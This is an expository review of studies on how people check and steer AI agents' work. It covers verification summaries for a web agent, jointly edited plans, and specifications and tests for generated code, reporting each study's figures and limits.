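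*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that lists its steps as it goes. Each of the paper's three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

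In the second study, participants judged finished answers using one of three summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with links to the evidence, or a checklist of requirements and assumptions. When the answer was wrong, they judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the paragraph and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. Participants' reasons are more informative. Many who accepted a wrong answer said that the process looked reasonable. The flowchart, which emphasised process most, hid mistakes made within a step.

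Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then combined the best features in a new interface. It marked each requirement with a tick, a question mark or a cross, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the relevant screenshots. Participants in the third study used this interface for some tasks and the original list of steps for others. They were right in 77.1% of cases with the new interface and 72.9% with the old one, a difference too small to mean much. With the new interface, they took an average of 230 seconds to reject a wrong answer, compared with 271 with the old one. They were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, rating their confidence at 4.82 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.64.

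Twelve people are too few to settle the matter. The time saving could be due to chance. The rise in confidence is only just distinguishable from chance, but it has a plausible cause. The researchers made the ticks by hand from what the agent reported, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick. Participants could also browse the web and redo the tasks themselves, which they said they would not always do in everyday life.

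*HoT* (2025) reports a similar trade-off with highlighting. A language model marked the facts in a question that supported each part of its answer, and people had up to two minutes to judge whether the answer was right. With highlights, they took 47 seconds on average instead of 62. Their accuracy on correct answers rose from 78.8% to 84.5%, though someone who accepted every answer would score 100% on these. Their accuracy on wrong answers fell to 54.8%, barely better than chance. The highlights therefore lowered both c and d. Overall accuracy may still rise, because models are right more often than wrong, but the purpose of the check is to catch wrong answers.

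The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a study in which 125 undergraduates each received ten worked solutions to school maths problems. One solution was correct, and the other nine each contained a deliberate mistake. Each student saw the solutions in one of four forms: plain text, text shown one step at a time with coloured quantities, lines of simple code, or a graph linking each quantity to the ones it came from.

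Students judged 85.6% of the solutions correctly with the graph and 73.5% with plain text, with the other two forms in between. But nine in ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected every solution would have scored 90%. Identifying the wrong step is a better test, and students did this 85.2% of the time with the graph and 66.1% with plain text. They did better on this test with each kind of interactive display than with plain text, but were not significantly faster with any of them.

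For the illustrative task with p = 0.1 and L = 60 minutes, raising d from 66.1% to 85.2% would increase the value of a check from about 4.0 to 5.1 minutes. But the students knew they were looking for mistakes and encountered them constantly. In ordinary use, where most outputs are right, people may look less carefully at the same graph.

These results fit together if what an artefact shows matters more than how neat it is. The graph in the maths study showed the faulty step itself, while the checklist showed the agent's opinion of its own work. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared kinds of content more directly, using an AI fact-checking assistant that made people more accurate. People relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its explanation, confidence and verdict, but their trust was more appropriate when it displayed only search results and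 evidence. The *HoT* result shows that evidence can mislead too, since a reader who sees only the facts a model has marked may stop looking for others.

Offering alternatives doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a test on 122 questions that an AI model answered with low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model's first choice was right. On the 76 questions where the first choice was wrong, the gain was only 5.3 points, which could be chance.

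People's opinions of a tool are a poor guide to whether it works. Users of *HANSEL* (2026), which links a web agent's answer to highlighted evidence on the pages it visited, found answers much easier to verify than with an ordinary interface (an average rating of 4.43 versus 2.43). But people can find verification easy and still miss the error, as users of the agent checklist did.

More evidence can also give the user more work. *VArify* (2026), a system for checking AI answers about food science, starts with an overview, so the user needs to open individual relationships and source passages only where something looks doubtful. It is unclear whether this reduces the total effort or moves it elsewhere. Users of a staged design can also miss an error that doesn't show in the overview, because they have no reason to open the details.

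### The same table in four tools

Outside the laboratory, the form of an artefact also affects which errors people look for. The data-cleaning comparison by He and colleagues illustrates this well, although its 40 participants did no better overall with one tool than with another. The participants, freelancers with an average of five and a half years' experience, first cleaned a table of game ratings to fairly strict instructions, then a table of used cars with more freedom. Since there is more than one right way to clean a table, He and colleagues compared the results with several reasonable solutions prepared in advance. Even on the stricter task, only a few people in each group came close to any of these solutions.

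Excel and OpenRefine keep the data in view, and people using them tended to fix problems as they noticed them. One Excel user began with a column simply because it had many visible gaps. Jupyter notebooks show the data only when the user asks for it, and each change requires code. This encouraged more systematic changes, but people spent a lot of time on mistakes in their code. What they fixed next often depended on the few rows they had chosen to display.

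ChatGPT users worked more passively. They often let the AI decide what was wrong with the data, adopted its suggestions directly, and expected a complete solution from one request. They reported low frustration and mental effort, even though they had no separate steps to inspect. Some participants said they normally use AI to help write code for Excel or Jupyter, which leaves them with a formula or script to read.

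Each tool makes some errors easy to find and others hard. In a spreadsheet, an empty cell is easy to spot, but a salary that is ordinary overall and far too high for one profession is not, and only a few participants looked for anomalies of that kind. The display also misled some participants. Two OpenRefine users thought that filtering the view had removed rows from the data, a mistake no Excel user made. Some Excel users submitted leftover working columns that were not visible on the screen.

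Many participants also said they submitted their work because they did not know how to improve it, not because they were satisfied with it. Easier checking would not have helped them much, because they did not know what to check. He and colleagues suggest checklists, which would at least give people somewhere to start.

### Cheap claims and expensive checking

In the cases so far, one person does each check, but a scientific paper has many readers, and each has to work out separately whether its claims hold. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, argues that AI has upset the system that kept this manageable. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work, which discouraged people from producing bad ones. AI has made plausible papers easy to write, but checking them still takes a lot of work.

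Reviewers can keep up only while the total time needed to check all the papers stays within the time they have. Suppose a field's reviewers can spare 10,000 hours a year and a proper review takes five hours, so they can handle 2,000 papers. If AI raises the number to 6,000, they have an hour and forty minutes for each. Ma cites signs of this pressure, including a report in *Nature* that AI had written 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference.

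Better AI reviewers would help, and current models are stronger than those in some of the discouraging tests Ma cites. But Ma doubts that better reviewers will be enough, because paper mills, which sell fake research, can keep using cheap, unreliable systems as long as journals reward anything that looks plausible.

Ma proposes that authors publish the structure of their argument as a graph alongside the paper. An author usually knows which evidence supports which claim and what the argument assumes, but every reader has to reconstruct this from continuous prose. The graph's nodes are claims, pieces of evidence, assumptions and definitions, and its links record relations such as "supports" and "contradicts". A reviewer can examine one claim with its evidence and attach an objection at that point in the graph. People can edit the graph in a browser while AI agents edit the same file.

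Ma calls these graphs "blueprints", after a tool for planning formal proofs, and acknowledges that the comparison has a limit. A computer can check each step of a formal proof but can't certify in the same way that a survey supports a claim about voters. The software can catch structural faults, such as a claim marked as supported with nothing linked to it, but a reviewer still has to judge the content.

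The graph moves work from readers to the author. If it takes six hours to make and saves each reader half an hour, 12 readers must use it to make up the time. Earlier schemes for structured publishing stalled largely because authors did the extra work and got little in return. Ma expects AI agents to take over much of this work. That would make the graph easier for honest authors to produce, but it would also let a paper mill produce a convincing graph as easily as a convincing paper.

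Ma accepts that people could game the system, and claims only that explicit links would make some inconsistencies easier to find. Ma also concedes that an author can hide the hardest part of an argument inside one large, vague point, and that journals might end up demanding more from authors without saving reviewers any time. The hypothesis that graphs reduce the work of checking is still untested. Ma proposes comparing how long reviewers take and how many errors they find with papers and with graphs. Given what happened with the agent checklist, such a study should also record how confident reviewers are when they miss errors.

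## Plans that people and AI agents edit together

Many AI agents write a plan before they act, which often lets a person look for mistakes early. Mistakes are easy to fix at that point because the agent has not yet bought, sent or deleted anything. Researchers call it co-planning when a person and an agent settle the plan together. In experiments, however, people have often missed faults in a plan, and their edits have sometimes made good plans worse.

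### From request to plan to action

Magentic-UI, the agent whose list of steps people checked in the aquarium task, has a typical design. As Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe it, a component called the Orchestrator directs several specialised agents, including one that browses the web and one that writes and runs code. Suppose a user asks for a spreadsheet of the latest papers on AI systems that operate computers. The work then goes through four stages:

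1. Clarification: if the request is unclear, the Orchestrator asks a question.
2. Planning: the Orchestrator writes a list of steps, each with a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it. Here, the web agent will search for papers and the coding agent will put them in a spreadsheet.
3. Editing: the user rewrites steps directly or asks for changes in a message. The Orchestrator updates the plan, and this continues until the user accepts it.
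4. Execution: the Orchestrator works through the list. In each round, it judges whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still works, then gives an agent its next instruction. If the plan no longer works, it drafts a new one for the user to approve.

Mozannar and colleagues expect editing plans together to help in several ways. A plan can expose a misunderstanding before the agent spends an hour acting on it. It also lets users add what they know. If the agent plans to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, a user who knows that only Microsoft's website has the official one can change that step. Some users also plan better than the agent in their own field. Once both agree on a plan, the user can use it to follow the agent's progress without watching every click.

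Magentic-UI's plans are in plain language, which makes them easy to read and edit. A Python program could express more complicated plans, but fewer users would understand it. Mozannar and colleagues say that the plan on the screen does not match the agent's internal representation, although they also describe the list of steps as shared between user and agent. They may mean that the agent starts from the accepted steps but, as it works, turns them into further instructions that the user does not edit. If so, editing the plan influences what the agent does but does not fully determine it.

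Twelve people tried the system in an hour-long study. Several found that it followed their plans faithfully, but three made changes that it did not act on, so in those cases the plan failed the test of effect. One of the three complained that the system seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do".

### A plan as a graph

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AMBIPOM, a prototype that draws the plan as a graph. The graph shows which steps depend on which, whereas a numbered list shows only their order. Each box is a subtask with its own agent, inputs and outputs. An arrow runs from each output to the subtask that uses it, and the arrows never form a loop.

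For example, suppose a shop owner wants to post a gift to the shop's ten best customers and asks an agent what the postage will cost. The agent proposes this plan:

| Step | Subtask | Needs | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Find the ten customers who spent the most last year | – | customers |
| B | Look up each customer's country | customers | countries |
| C | Look up the courier's price list | – | prices |
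| D | Add up the prices of the ten parcels | countries, prices | total |

The agent can do C at the same time as A and B, but D has to wait for both B and C. Suppose every parcel costs €10, so the total is €100. The owner then hears of a courier that charges €6 per kilogram and edits C to look up that courier's prices. D still adds up ten prices and now gets €60. But each gift weighs two kilograms, so the true cost is €120. The new wording of C was fine, but it made D's total wrong, and the owner may now switch to the more expensive courier.

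To repair the plan, the owner has to add a step that finds the weight of a gift and change D so that it multiplies each price by the weight. The graph may not show that these changes are needed, because the arrow from C to D still looks valid if C's output is still called "prices". If the owner renames the output "price per kilogram", the software can at least warn that it doesn't match D's input.

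He, Kim and colleagues classify the ways of changing a plan along three axes:

- Mode: the person edits the graph directly, or gives verbal feedback that a language model turns into a revision.
- Scope: the change covers the whole plan or a selected part.
- Level: the change is small, such as rewording a step, or compound, such as splitting one step into two or merging several into one.

The owner's edit to C was direct and small. The owner could instead have told the model that the new courier charges by weight. If P is the plan, S is the selected part and F is the feedback, the revised plan P′ is

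whole plan: P′ = planner(P, F)

selected part: P′ = planner(S, F) + the rest of P, unchanged

When someone selects part of a plan to revise, AMBIPOM shows the model only that part and its connections to the rest of the plan, and the model must preserve those connections. This protects the other steps from unwanted changes. But if the owner selects only step C, it also protects step D, which is now wrong.

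### Editing good plans and bad ones

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how much people's involvement helps. The 248 participants, recruited online, were in four groups of about 60. One group could only edit the agent's plans, one could only step in during execution, one could do both, and one could do neither.

Every participant worked through six everyday tasks in a simulation: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo. All participants received the same starting plans, and those for the first three tasks contained faults.

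In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan listed both as parts of one main step, but the software turned each main step into exactly one action, so the agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The fix was to split the step in two. The plan makes sense in English, so a participant could find the fault only by remembering from the tutorial how the software carries out a step.

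The table shows how often each group got the right result.

| Task | Starting plan | No involvement | Planning only | Execution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | Faulty | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card | Faulty | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Television repair | Faulty | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | Perfect | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | Perfect | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
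| Trip to Japan | Perfect | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing helped with the currency plan, although most participants still missed the fault. On the researchers' scale of 1 to 5, editing raised that plan's average rating from 2.0 to about 2.4, but lowered the ratings of the three perfect plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. It also made the faulty repair plan slightly worse. Overall, people who took part in both stages did about as well as people who took part in neither, and the small difference could be chance. Taking part made the work more demanding and left people less confident.

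Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. He, Demartini and Gadiraju counted trust as well calibrated when someone trusted a perfect plan or distrusted an imperfect one. Trust was well calibrated in only 3% to 27% of cases for the three tasks with faulty plans, depending on the task and group, compared with 75% to 97% for the other three. Each group averaged about 50%, which is what a person would score by trusting all six starting plans. Being able to edit the plans did not improve these judgements on any task.

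A good plan also did not guarantee a good result. Of 717 cases in which the agent had a perfect plan, 235 still ended wrongly, almost all because the agent entered a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. For the trip to Japan, it often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Participants involved in execution could reject each action before it happened, which raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, but most of them still did not reject the wrong itinerary.

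He, Demartini and Gadiraju conclude that involving people in execution brings more consistent benefits than involving them in planning. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because involving people in execution clearly improved the results on only one task, the trip to Japan. The study may also understate how much people can contribute, since participants could not change the plan once execution had begun. For example, a participant who noticed halfway through the currency task that the dollar sale was missing could not add it.

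A current agent would probably make both currency transactions without anyone splitting the step. The findings about trust are more likely to still apply, because better models also write plausible plans and the people reading them have not changed.

### Repairing the whole plan or a part of it

The AMBIPOM study gave people more ways to edit plans. Its 13 participants worked at an industry research lab and used language models daily. Each repaired eight plans, four with the full system and four with a simpler version that allowed only small direct edits and feedback on the whole plan.

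Participants reached the right answer 63.5% of the time with the full system and 71.2% with the simpler one. These results give no sign that the extra tools improved the plans, though the study had too few people to show that the simpler version is better. They did find direct editing less mentally demanding in the full system, and they liked having the AI split or merge steps for them.

Most participants mixed the methods, using verbal feedback for large changes and direct edits for small repairs. They found feedback on the whole plan easy but risky, and one compared it to rolling dice. They mostly told the AI what to do, such as split a step, and only 9 of their 178 messages described a problem for it to solve. Ten participants inspected the plan before running it, while the other three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to fix.

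Early in a session, people recalculated figures and inspected intermediate results, but later they often accepted output that looked plausible. He, Kim and colleagues attribute this decline in checking to fatigue, as sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes. Trust may have risen too. Participants began with an average trust in language models of 3.6 out of 7, and afterwards rated their trust in the AI's splits and merges at 5.5. These were different questions, so the ratings only roughly measure change.

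He, Kim and colleagues also tested how well a language model revises a plan when told what to change. They took 200 correct plans, damaged them in seven ways to make 1,150 broken ones, and wrote an instruction for repairing each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, revised either the whole plan or only the selected part. For the 250 broken plans that solved arithmetic problems, the researchers also ran the revised plans to check whether they gave the right answer.

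| Repair needed | Whole plan revised | Selected part revised |
|---|---|---|
| Add a missing step | 86% | 13% |
| Reword a step | 86% | 90% |
| Assign a different agent | 86% | 80% |
| Merge consecutive steps | 86% | 86% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76% | 2% |
| Average | 84% | 54.5% |

Revising a part worked about as well when the repair affected only that part, but failed when other steps had to change too, as they do in the postage plan. Letting the model see the whole plan while it revised the selected part raised the average to 65.7%, but also letting it change the connections lowered the average to 50.6%.

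Targeted revision protected the rest of the plan, since the software left every other step alone. Revising the whole plan also left 97% to 100% of those steps unchanged on average, depending on the repair. The participant who compared whole-plan revision to rolling dice may have been too pessimistic, although the benchmark's instructions named the exact steps to change, and real users are often vaguer.

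In another method, the model wrote a list of edits for the software to apply one by one. The person can inspect each change in the list, but the method's average accuracy was only 55.3%, and 53 of the 250 lists contained an edit that the software could not apply.

The broken plans each had one artificial fault. To test natural faults, the researchers collected 51 faulty plans that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written, many with several connected faults, and had a much stronger model play the user and give the feedback. Of the 26 arithmetic plans, 61.5% gave the right answer after a revision of the whole plan, and none did after a targeted revision. Neither method fixed any of the four plans that chained several lookups. The sample is small, but the results suggest that selecting the faulty part is itself hard.

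### Changing the plan while the work is under way

In both experiments, participants received a plan and then judged it. But people often discover what they want only after they see some results. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built Cocoa, a system that lets researchers move back and forth between planning and execution.

Cocoa works inside a document. A researcher highlights a question in their notes, and the agent proposes several plans for answering it. The researcher picks one, edits it, and assigns each step to the agent or to themselves. The agent pauses when it reaches one of the researcher's steps. The researcher can also correct the results of a step before the next one uses them, for instance by deleting irrelevant papers from a list.

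When an edit breaks a plan, Cocoa tries to repair it. Suppose one step chooses a few starting papers and the next searches for similar ones. If the researcher changes the first step to list prominent authors, the next no longer makes sense, so Cocoa replaces the later steps with new ones. In the postage plan, this would help only if the software detected that a price per kilogram is not the price of a parcel. Cocoa can also replace too much, and some participants wanted to keep the old steps because the results were still useful.

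Sixteen researchers worked on questions from their own projects using Cocoa and an ordinary chat window, both running the same agent. They found Cocoa easier to steer (a median rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for the chat), but not significantly more useful or harder to use. With Cocoa, they spent 34% of the session reading the agent's output without changing anything, compared with 54% with the chat, and they edited about a third of the steps in their plans.

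The study shows that people felt more in control, but not that they got better answers. The chat also had no editable plan, so the benefit could come from having one at all rather than from being able to change it midway.

In the lab, most people using Cocoa gave every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because time was short. When seven of them used it for a week, they kept more steps for themselves, such as reading papers closely and developing arguments. One participant often kept the final step because it concerned the project's main new idea. Nobody had done it before, the participant said, "so I don't trust the agent".

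People also differed in how they ran the plan. Some went one step at a time, because a bad list of papers at the start would spoil every later step. Others ran all the steps at once and went back if they saw a problem, which saved time when nothing needed fixing.

Magentic-UI also lets users intervene by pausing the agent or taking over its browser, and the agent can ask for help when it gets stuck. Mozannar and colleagues tested this on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, with a language model playing the user. When the simulated user had access to a person's written solution, accuracy rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although the agent asked for help in only 10% of the tasks. But the simulated user had also commented on the plans, and it supplied the final answer itself in 18% of the tasks, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from intervening during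 execution. Also, few real users start with a written solution.

### A record that outlasts the plan

A plan lists steps but rarely records why the goal changed or what people tried and abandoned. Wang and Lu (2025), in *Interaction, Process, Infrastructure*, argue that people have become the "human glue" between AI tools. For example, a writing assistant may produce a project plan but have no information about the code that someone later writes to carry it out. The person has to explain the goal again to each tool and keep track of how the pieces fit together.

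Wang and Lu propose a lasting record of the work that people and agents can both inspect and edit, whichever tool they are using. It would have five parts: the current understanding of the problem, how the work is organised, the available actions, the workspace with its drafts and results, and reflections on what is going well or needs to change.

In a later version of the paper, Wang and Lu distinguish three kinds of change to such a record, which the postage plan can illustrate. Reframing changes the goal, as when the owner decides that the aim is to thank customers and that a card would do. Reorganization changes how the work fits together, as when a step is added to find the weight. Reorientation moves attention to another part of the problem, as when the owner sets the courier aside to choose the gift first. An ordinary plan can show that a step is new, but it usually has no place to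 record that the aim has changed.

The proposal is conceptual, and Wang and Lu report no experiment with it. It addresses a real gap but would give people more to read and maintain. Some participants in the *Plan-Then-Execute* study already found the agent's plans too detailed.

### When to edit and when to step in

Editing a plan can do harm as well as good. It pays on average when

f × g > (1 − f) × h

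where

- f is the share of plans that are faulty
- g is how much editing a faulty plan raises the chance of success
- h is how much editing a good plan lowers it.

In the study by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, people who could edit plans but not intervene in execution did about 10 percentage points worse on the three perfect plans than people with no involvement. On the currency plan, they did 10 points better. If these effects were typical, editing would improve results overall only when more than half of all plans were faulty. The figures are rough, and the drop was statistically clear only for the alarms, but they show that editing can harm results as much as it helps.

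Editing plans indiscriminately is even less worthwhile when the planner makes fewer mistakes. When He, Kim and colleagues asked three OpenAI models for 200 plans each, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the software could not read, GPT-4o-mini wrote 28 faulty plans, and GPT-5-mini wrote 5. For editing all 200 of GPT-5-mini's plans to do no net harm, an edit would have to help a faulty plan 39 times as much as it hurts a good one.

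This is an argument against polishing plans, but users may still have good reason to read them. A user who knows where to buy the official charger has a specific reason to change a step, so the edit is likely to help. The best time for such edits is before the agent starts, when users can add what the agent can't know, such as their budget or preferences, and decide which steps to do themselves.

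Other decisions have to wait because neither the person nor the agent knows enough when they make the plan. A product may be out of stock, or the first search may turn up something more interesting than the original question. The itineraries for the trip to Japan did not exist until the agent had carried out part of the plan, so nobody could have chosen one in advance. For these decisions, the person needs to see the options as they arise and be able to change the remaining steps.

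Agents should ask for approval just before taking an action that the user cannot undo, even if it was in the plan. Magentic-UI asks before any action that its developers or a separate language model flags as risky. Participants wanted to approve payments and emails, but half saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Checking declined in the AMBIPOM sessions, so frequent requests for approval could also leave people with less attention for the important ones.

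After changing a plan, a person should check the steps that depend on the change. The quickest way is often to run the plan on one small case. The shop owner could try the new courier's prices on a single two-kilogram parcel, which should cost €12. If the total comes to €6, the weight is missing.

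## Specifications and tests that stand between a request and its code

Trying the new courier on one parcel works because the shop owner already knows the answer should be €12. Programmers write such cases as tests, which pair an input with its expected output so that a computer can check the program's result. A test is a small piece of a specification, which is a statement of what a program must do, but not how it must do it.

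*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls the difference between what a person means and what a program does the "intent gap". A human programmer often closes this gap by asking questions or knowing the field, but a language model may guess, and the code will still run and look right.

### One request, two programs

Suppose someone asks for a function that returns "the second largest number" in a list. A model might write either of these:

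```
def version_a(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[-2]

def version_b(numbers):
    return sorted(set(numbers))[-2]
```

Versions A and B both sort the list and take the second number from the end, but B removes repeats first. On the list 3, 8, 5, both return 5. On the list 5, 5, 3, A returns 5 and B returns 3. Either answer could be right. A teacher who wants the mark of the second-best pupil needs 5, because two pupils scored 5, while a shop that wants its second-highest price needs 3.

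To find the difference by reading the code, the person would have to know what `set` does and think of a list with repeats. The person has an easier task if the system shows the one case where the versions disagree and asks for the right answer. If the person says 3, the system discards version A. Version B still crashes on the list 5, 5, which has no second number once the repeats are removed, so somebody has to decide what should happen in that case too.

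A test settles one case, but a formal condition can cover every list:

```
assert result in numbers
assert len({x for x in numbers if x > result}) == 1
```

The first line of the specification requires the result to be in the list, and the second requires exactly one distinct value in the list to be larger than the result. For the list 5, 5, 3, only 3 satisfies both. Without the first line, 4 would also pass, so a specification can be too weak even when everything in it is true.

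Lahiri uses the term "intent formalisation" for turning an informal request into conditions that a computer can check. Tests are the lightest kind. Assertions like the two lines above are the next step up, and the computer checks them whenever the program runs. Languages such as Dafny go further, with a verifier that tries to prove that the code meets its conditions for every possible input. The most complete specifications let software generate the code from them. The 3DGen system has produced verified programs for reading 20 standard network formats this way.

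Lahiri points out that only the user can say whether a specification is what they meant. Cases with known outputs can still reveal some faults, because a specification should accept the right output for each case and reject a wrong one. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification for finding the elements that two lists share, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required everything in the result to be in both lists, but did not require the result to include every shared element. An automated check discovered that an empty list therefore always satisfied it.

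### Asking about the case that divides the candidates

TiCoder, a system that first appeared in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), automates the question about 5, 5, 3. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, give the procedure:

1. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests from the request.
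2. The system runs every test on every candidate.
3. It picks the test that splits the candidates most evenly and shows it to the person.
4. The person says that the test should pass, that it should fail, or that the function need not handle this input. In one variant, the person supplies the correct output instead of only rejecting a wrong one.
5. The system discards the candidates that contradict the answer, then returns to step 3 until it reaches a set number of questions or runs out of tests.
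6. It returns the approved tests and the remaining candidates, ranked by how many of the generated tests they pass.

The score for a test in step 3 is

score = min(P, F) / max(P, F)

where P is the number of remaining candidates that pass the test and F is the number that fail it. If six of ten candidates count repeats and four do not, the test "5, 5, 3 gives 5" scores 4/6, or 0.67. Either answer removes at least four candidates. The test "3, 8, 5 gives 5" scores 0, because all ten pass it and the answer would remove nothing.

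Fakhoury and colleagues tried this with 15 programmers from industry and academia. Each did three small tasks, picking the one correct program from five suggestions or saying that none was correct. They were right 40% of the time when they only saw the suggestions, 84% when they first judged two tests as right or wrong, and 64% when they first supplied the outputs of two tests. Only the improvement to 84% was statistically significant. Both variants reduced participants' reported mental load, and neither significantly changed the time they took.

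Judging an answer was easier than producing one. In one task, a function had to return the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer themselves wrote 3. After a mistake like this, the system discards every correct program. People might also accept a wrong output if the system proposed one, so Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip a question.

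In benchmark tests of TiCoder, a correct solution supplied the answers a user would give. On one set of short Python problems, a single yes-or-no answer raised the share of GPT-4's top suggestions that were correct from 67% to 82%. Four more answers added only two points. Real users make mistakes, so these figures are an upper limit. Putting one correct test in the model's prompt instead raised the share to 78%. With the test only in the prompt, the model can still suggest programs that fail it, which TiCoder's pruning would remove.

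Current models solve such small problems far more reliably, so the size of these gains is mostly of historical interest. Even with better models, the method can miss a mistake that all the candidates share, because it never shows the person a test on which the candidates agree. If all ten return 5 for the list 5, 5, 3, for example, that test scores 0 and is not shown.

### Writing the specification first

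In spec-driven development, a developer and a coding agent write a specification, a plan and a list of tasks before the agent writes any code. GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro support this process. These specifications are usually ordinary prose, so a person can read them but a computer can't check code against them directly. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes the specification as the one artefact that developers can review before any code exists. One practitioner's team writes "must" instead of "should" in its specifications, because an agent may treat "should" as optional.

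Whether a specification improves the code depends on what people put in it. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, asked 72 people to write a short Python program with ChatGPT, such as one that suggests meeting times. One group could start prompting immediately. Another first filled in a short template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The last group filled in a longer template, which also covered rules that must always hold, forbidden behaviour, edge cases and ways to break ties.

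| Group | Average failures in 33 hidden tests | Error in predicted pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| No template | 21.5 | 23 points too high |
| Short template | 19.7 | 6 points too high |
| Long template | 11.4 | 22 points too low |

The long template nearly halved the failures, while the short one made little difference. The difference between the groups was clear in a simple comparison but not after a stricter correction for multiple comparisons. The design also favoured the long template, because the hidden tests covered much the same kinds of rule as the template asked for. Even so, only one of the 72 programs passed every test. Onagh and Nayebi say that explicit specifications improved people's judgement of the code. The specifications did remove overconfidence, but people with the long template underestimated their programs about as much as people with no template overestimated theirs.

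More detail in a specification can also make the code worse. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) reports that on one benchmark, vaguer task descriptions consistently led to more correct code, because some of the words, names and constraints in the original descriptions had steered the models towards wrong solutions. A tie-breaking rule is still useful, since the model would otherwise have to guess, but a misleading name only makes the task easier to misread.

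For larger programs, a specification may help an agent judge how much it has to build. *SpecFirst* (2026) compares agents that start coding immediately with a system in which a separate agent first writes down how the program should behave. The agents without a specification tended to stop early, with turns still available.

*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people often don't read these specifications closely. The study interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development, and examined 266 active public code repositories. Agents drafted most of the specifications. Most of the tool users read them only in part or left the review to other agents, and nearly everyone checked the code mainly with tests that agents had written. In the repositories, 98.3% of specification files with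 a recorded history had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the line-by-line comments on specifications, though these records don't show who read a file without commenting.

Most practitioners said that specifications made agents more reliable, but they could not separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team posted on Reddit, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." Some practitioners found that reading the agent's draft specification showed them how the agent had understood their request and what they themselves had not yet decided. The draft then served as evidence for grounding, much as the wrong picture of the commuter hubs did, but people who only skim it lose that benefit.

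### Comparing a program with its description and its conditions

If nobody reads everything, software can at least compare the artefacts with one another. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) is an early system for this. It makes six comparisons among a program, a plain-language description and a set of formal conditions. In five of them, GPT-4 reconstructs one artefact from another, and the system compares the new version with the original.

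| Comparison | How Clover makes it | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Program with conditions | Dafny tries to prove that the program meets the conditions | A program that breaks a condition |
| Conditions to program | GPT-4 writes a new program from the conditions, and Clover compares outputs on five inputs | Conditions too weak to determine what the program does |
| Description to conditions | GPT-4 writes new conditions, and Dafny tries to prove them equivalent to the old ones | Conditions that are weaker than the description or differ from it |
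| Conditions to description | GPT-4 writes a new description and judges whether it matches the old one | A description that contradicts the conditions |
| Description to program | GPT-4 writes a new program, and Clover compares outputs on five inputs | A program that does something else |
| Program to description | GPT-4 writes a new description and judges whether it matches the old one | A description that misstates what the program does |

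Clover accepts a program only if it passes all six comparisons. In a test on 60 correct textbook-style programs, it accepted 45 with one attempt at each comparison, and 52 with ten attempts, where one success was enough to pass. Most rejections occurred because GPT-4 made mistakes in Dafny's syntax. Sun and colleagues also made four faulty versions of each program and its documents, and Clover accepted none of the 240.

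Some comparisons caught errors much more reliably than others. When the researchers weakened only the conditions, Dafny still proved every time that the program met them, but reconstructing the conditions from the description exposed the change in all 60 cases. GPT-4 was much worse at comparing two descriptions, and often failed to flag a detail that was missing from one of them.

Clover also checked 33 programs from another collection. It accepted 24, all correct. Six of the nine it rejected contained errors in their descriptions or conditions that the collection's makers had missed.

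But the comparisons can only detect disagreement among the description, conditions, and code. Suppose the person wants the function to return 3 for the list 5, 5, 3, but the model counts the repeated 5 as the second largest number. It describes the function as returning the second number in a list sorted from largest to smallest, writes matching conditions, and produces version A. All six comparisons can succeed even though the function returns 5 instead of 3.

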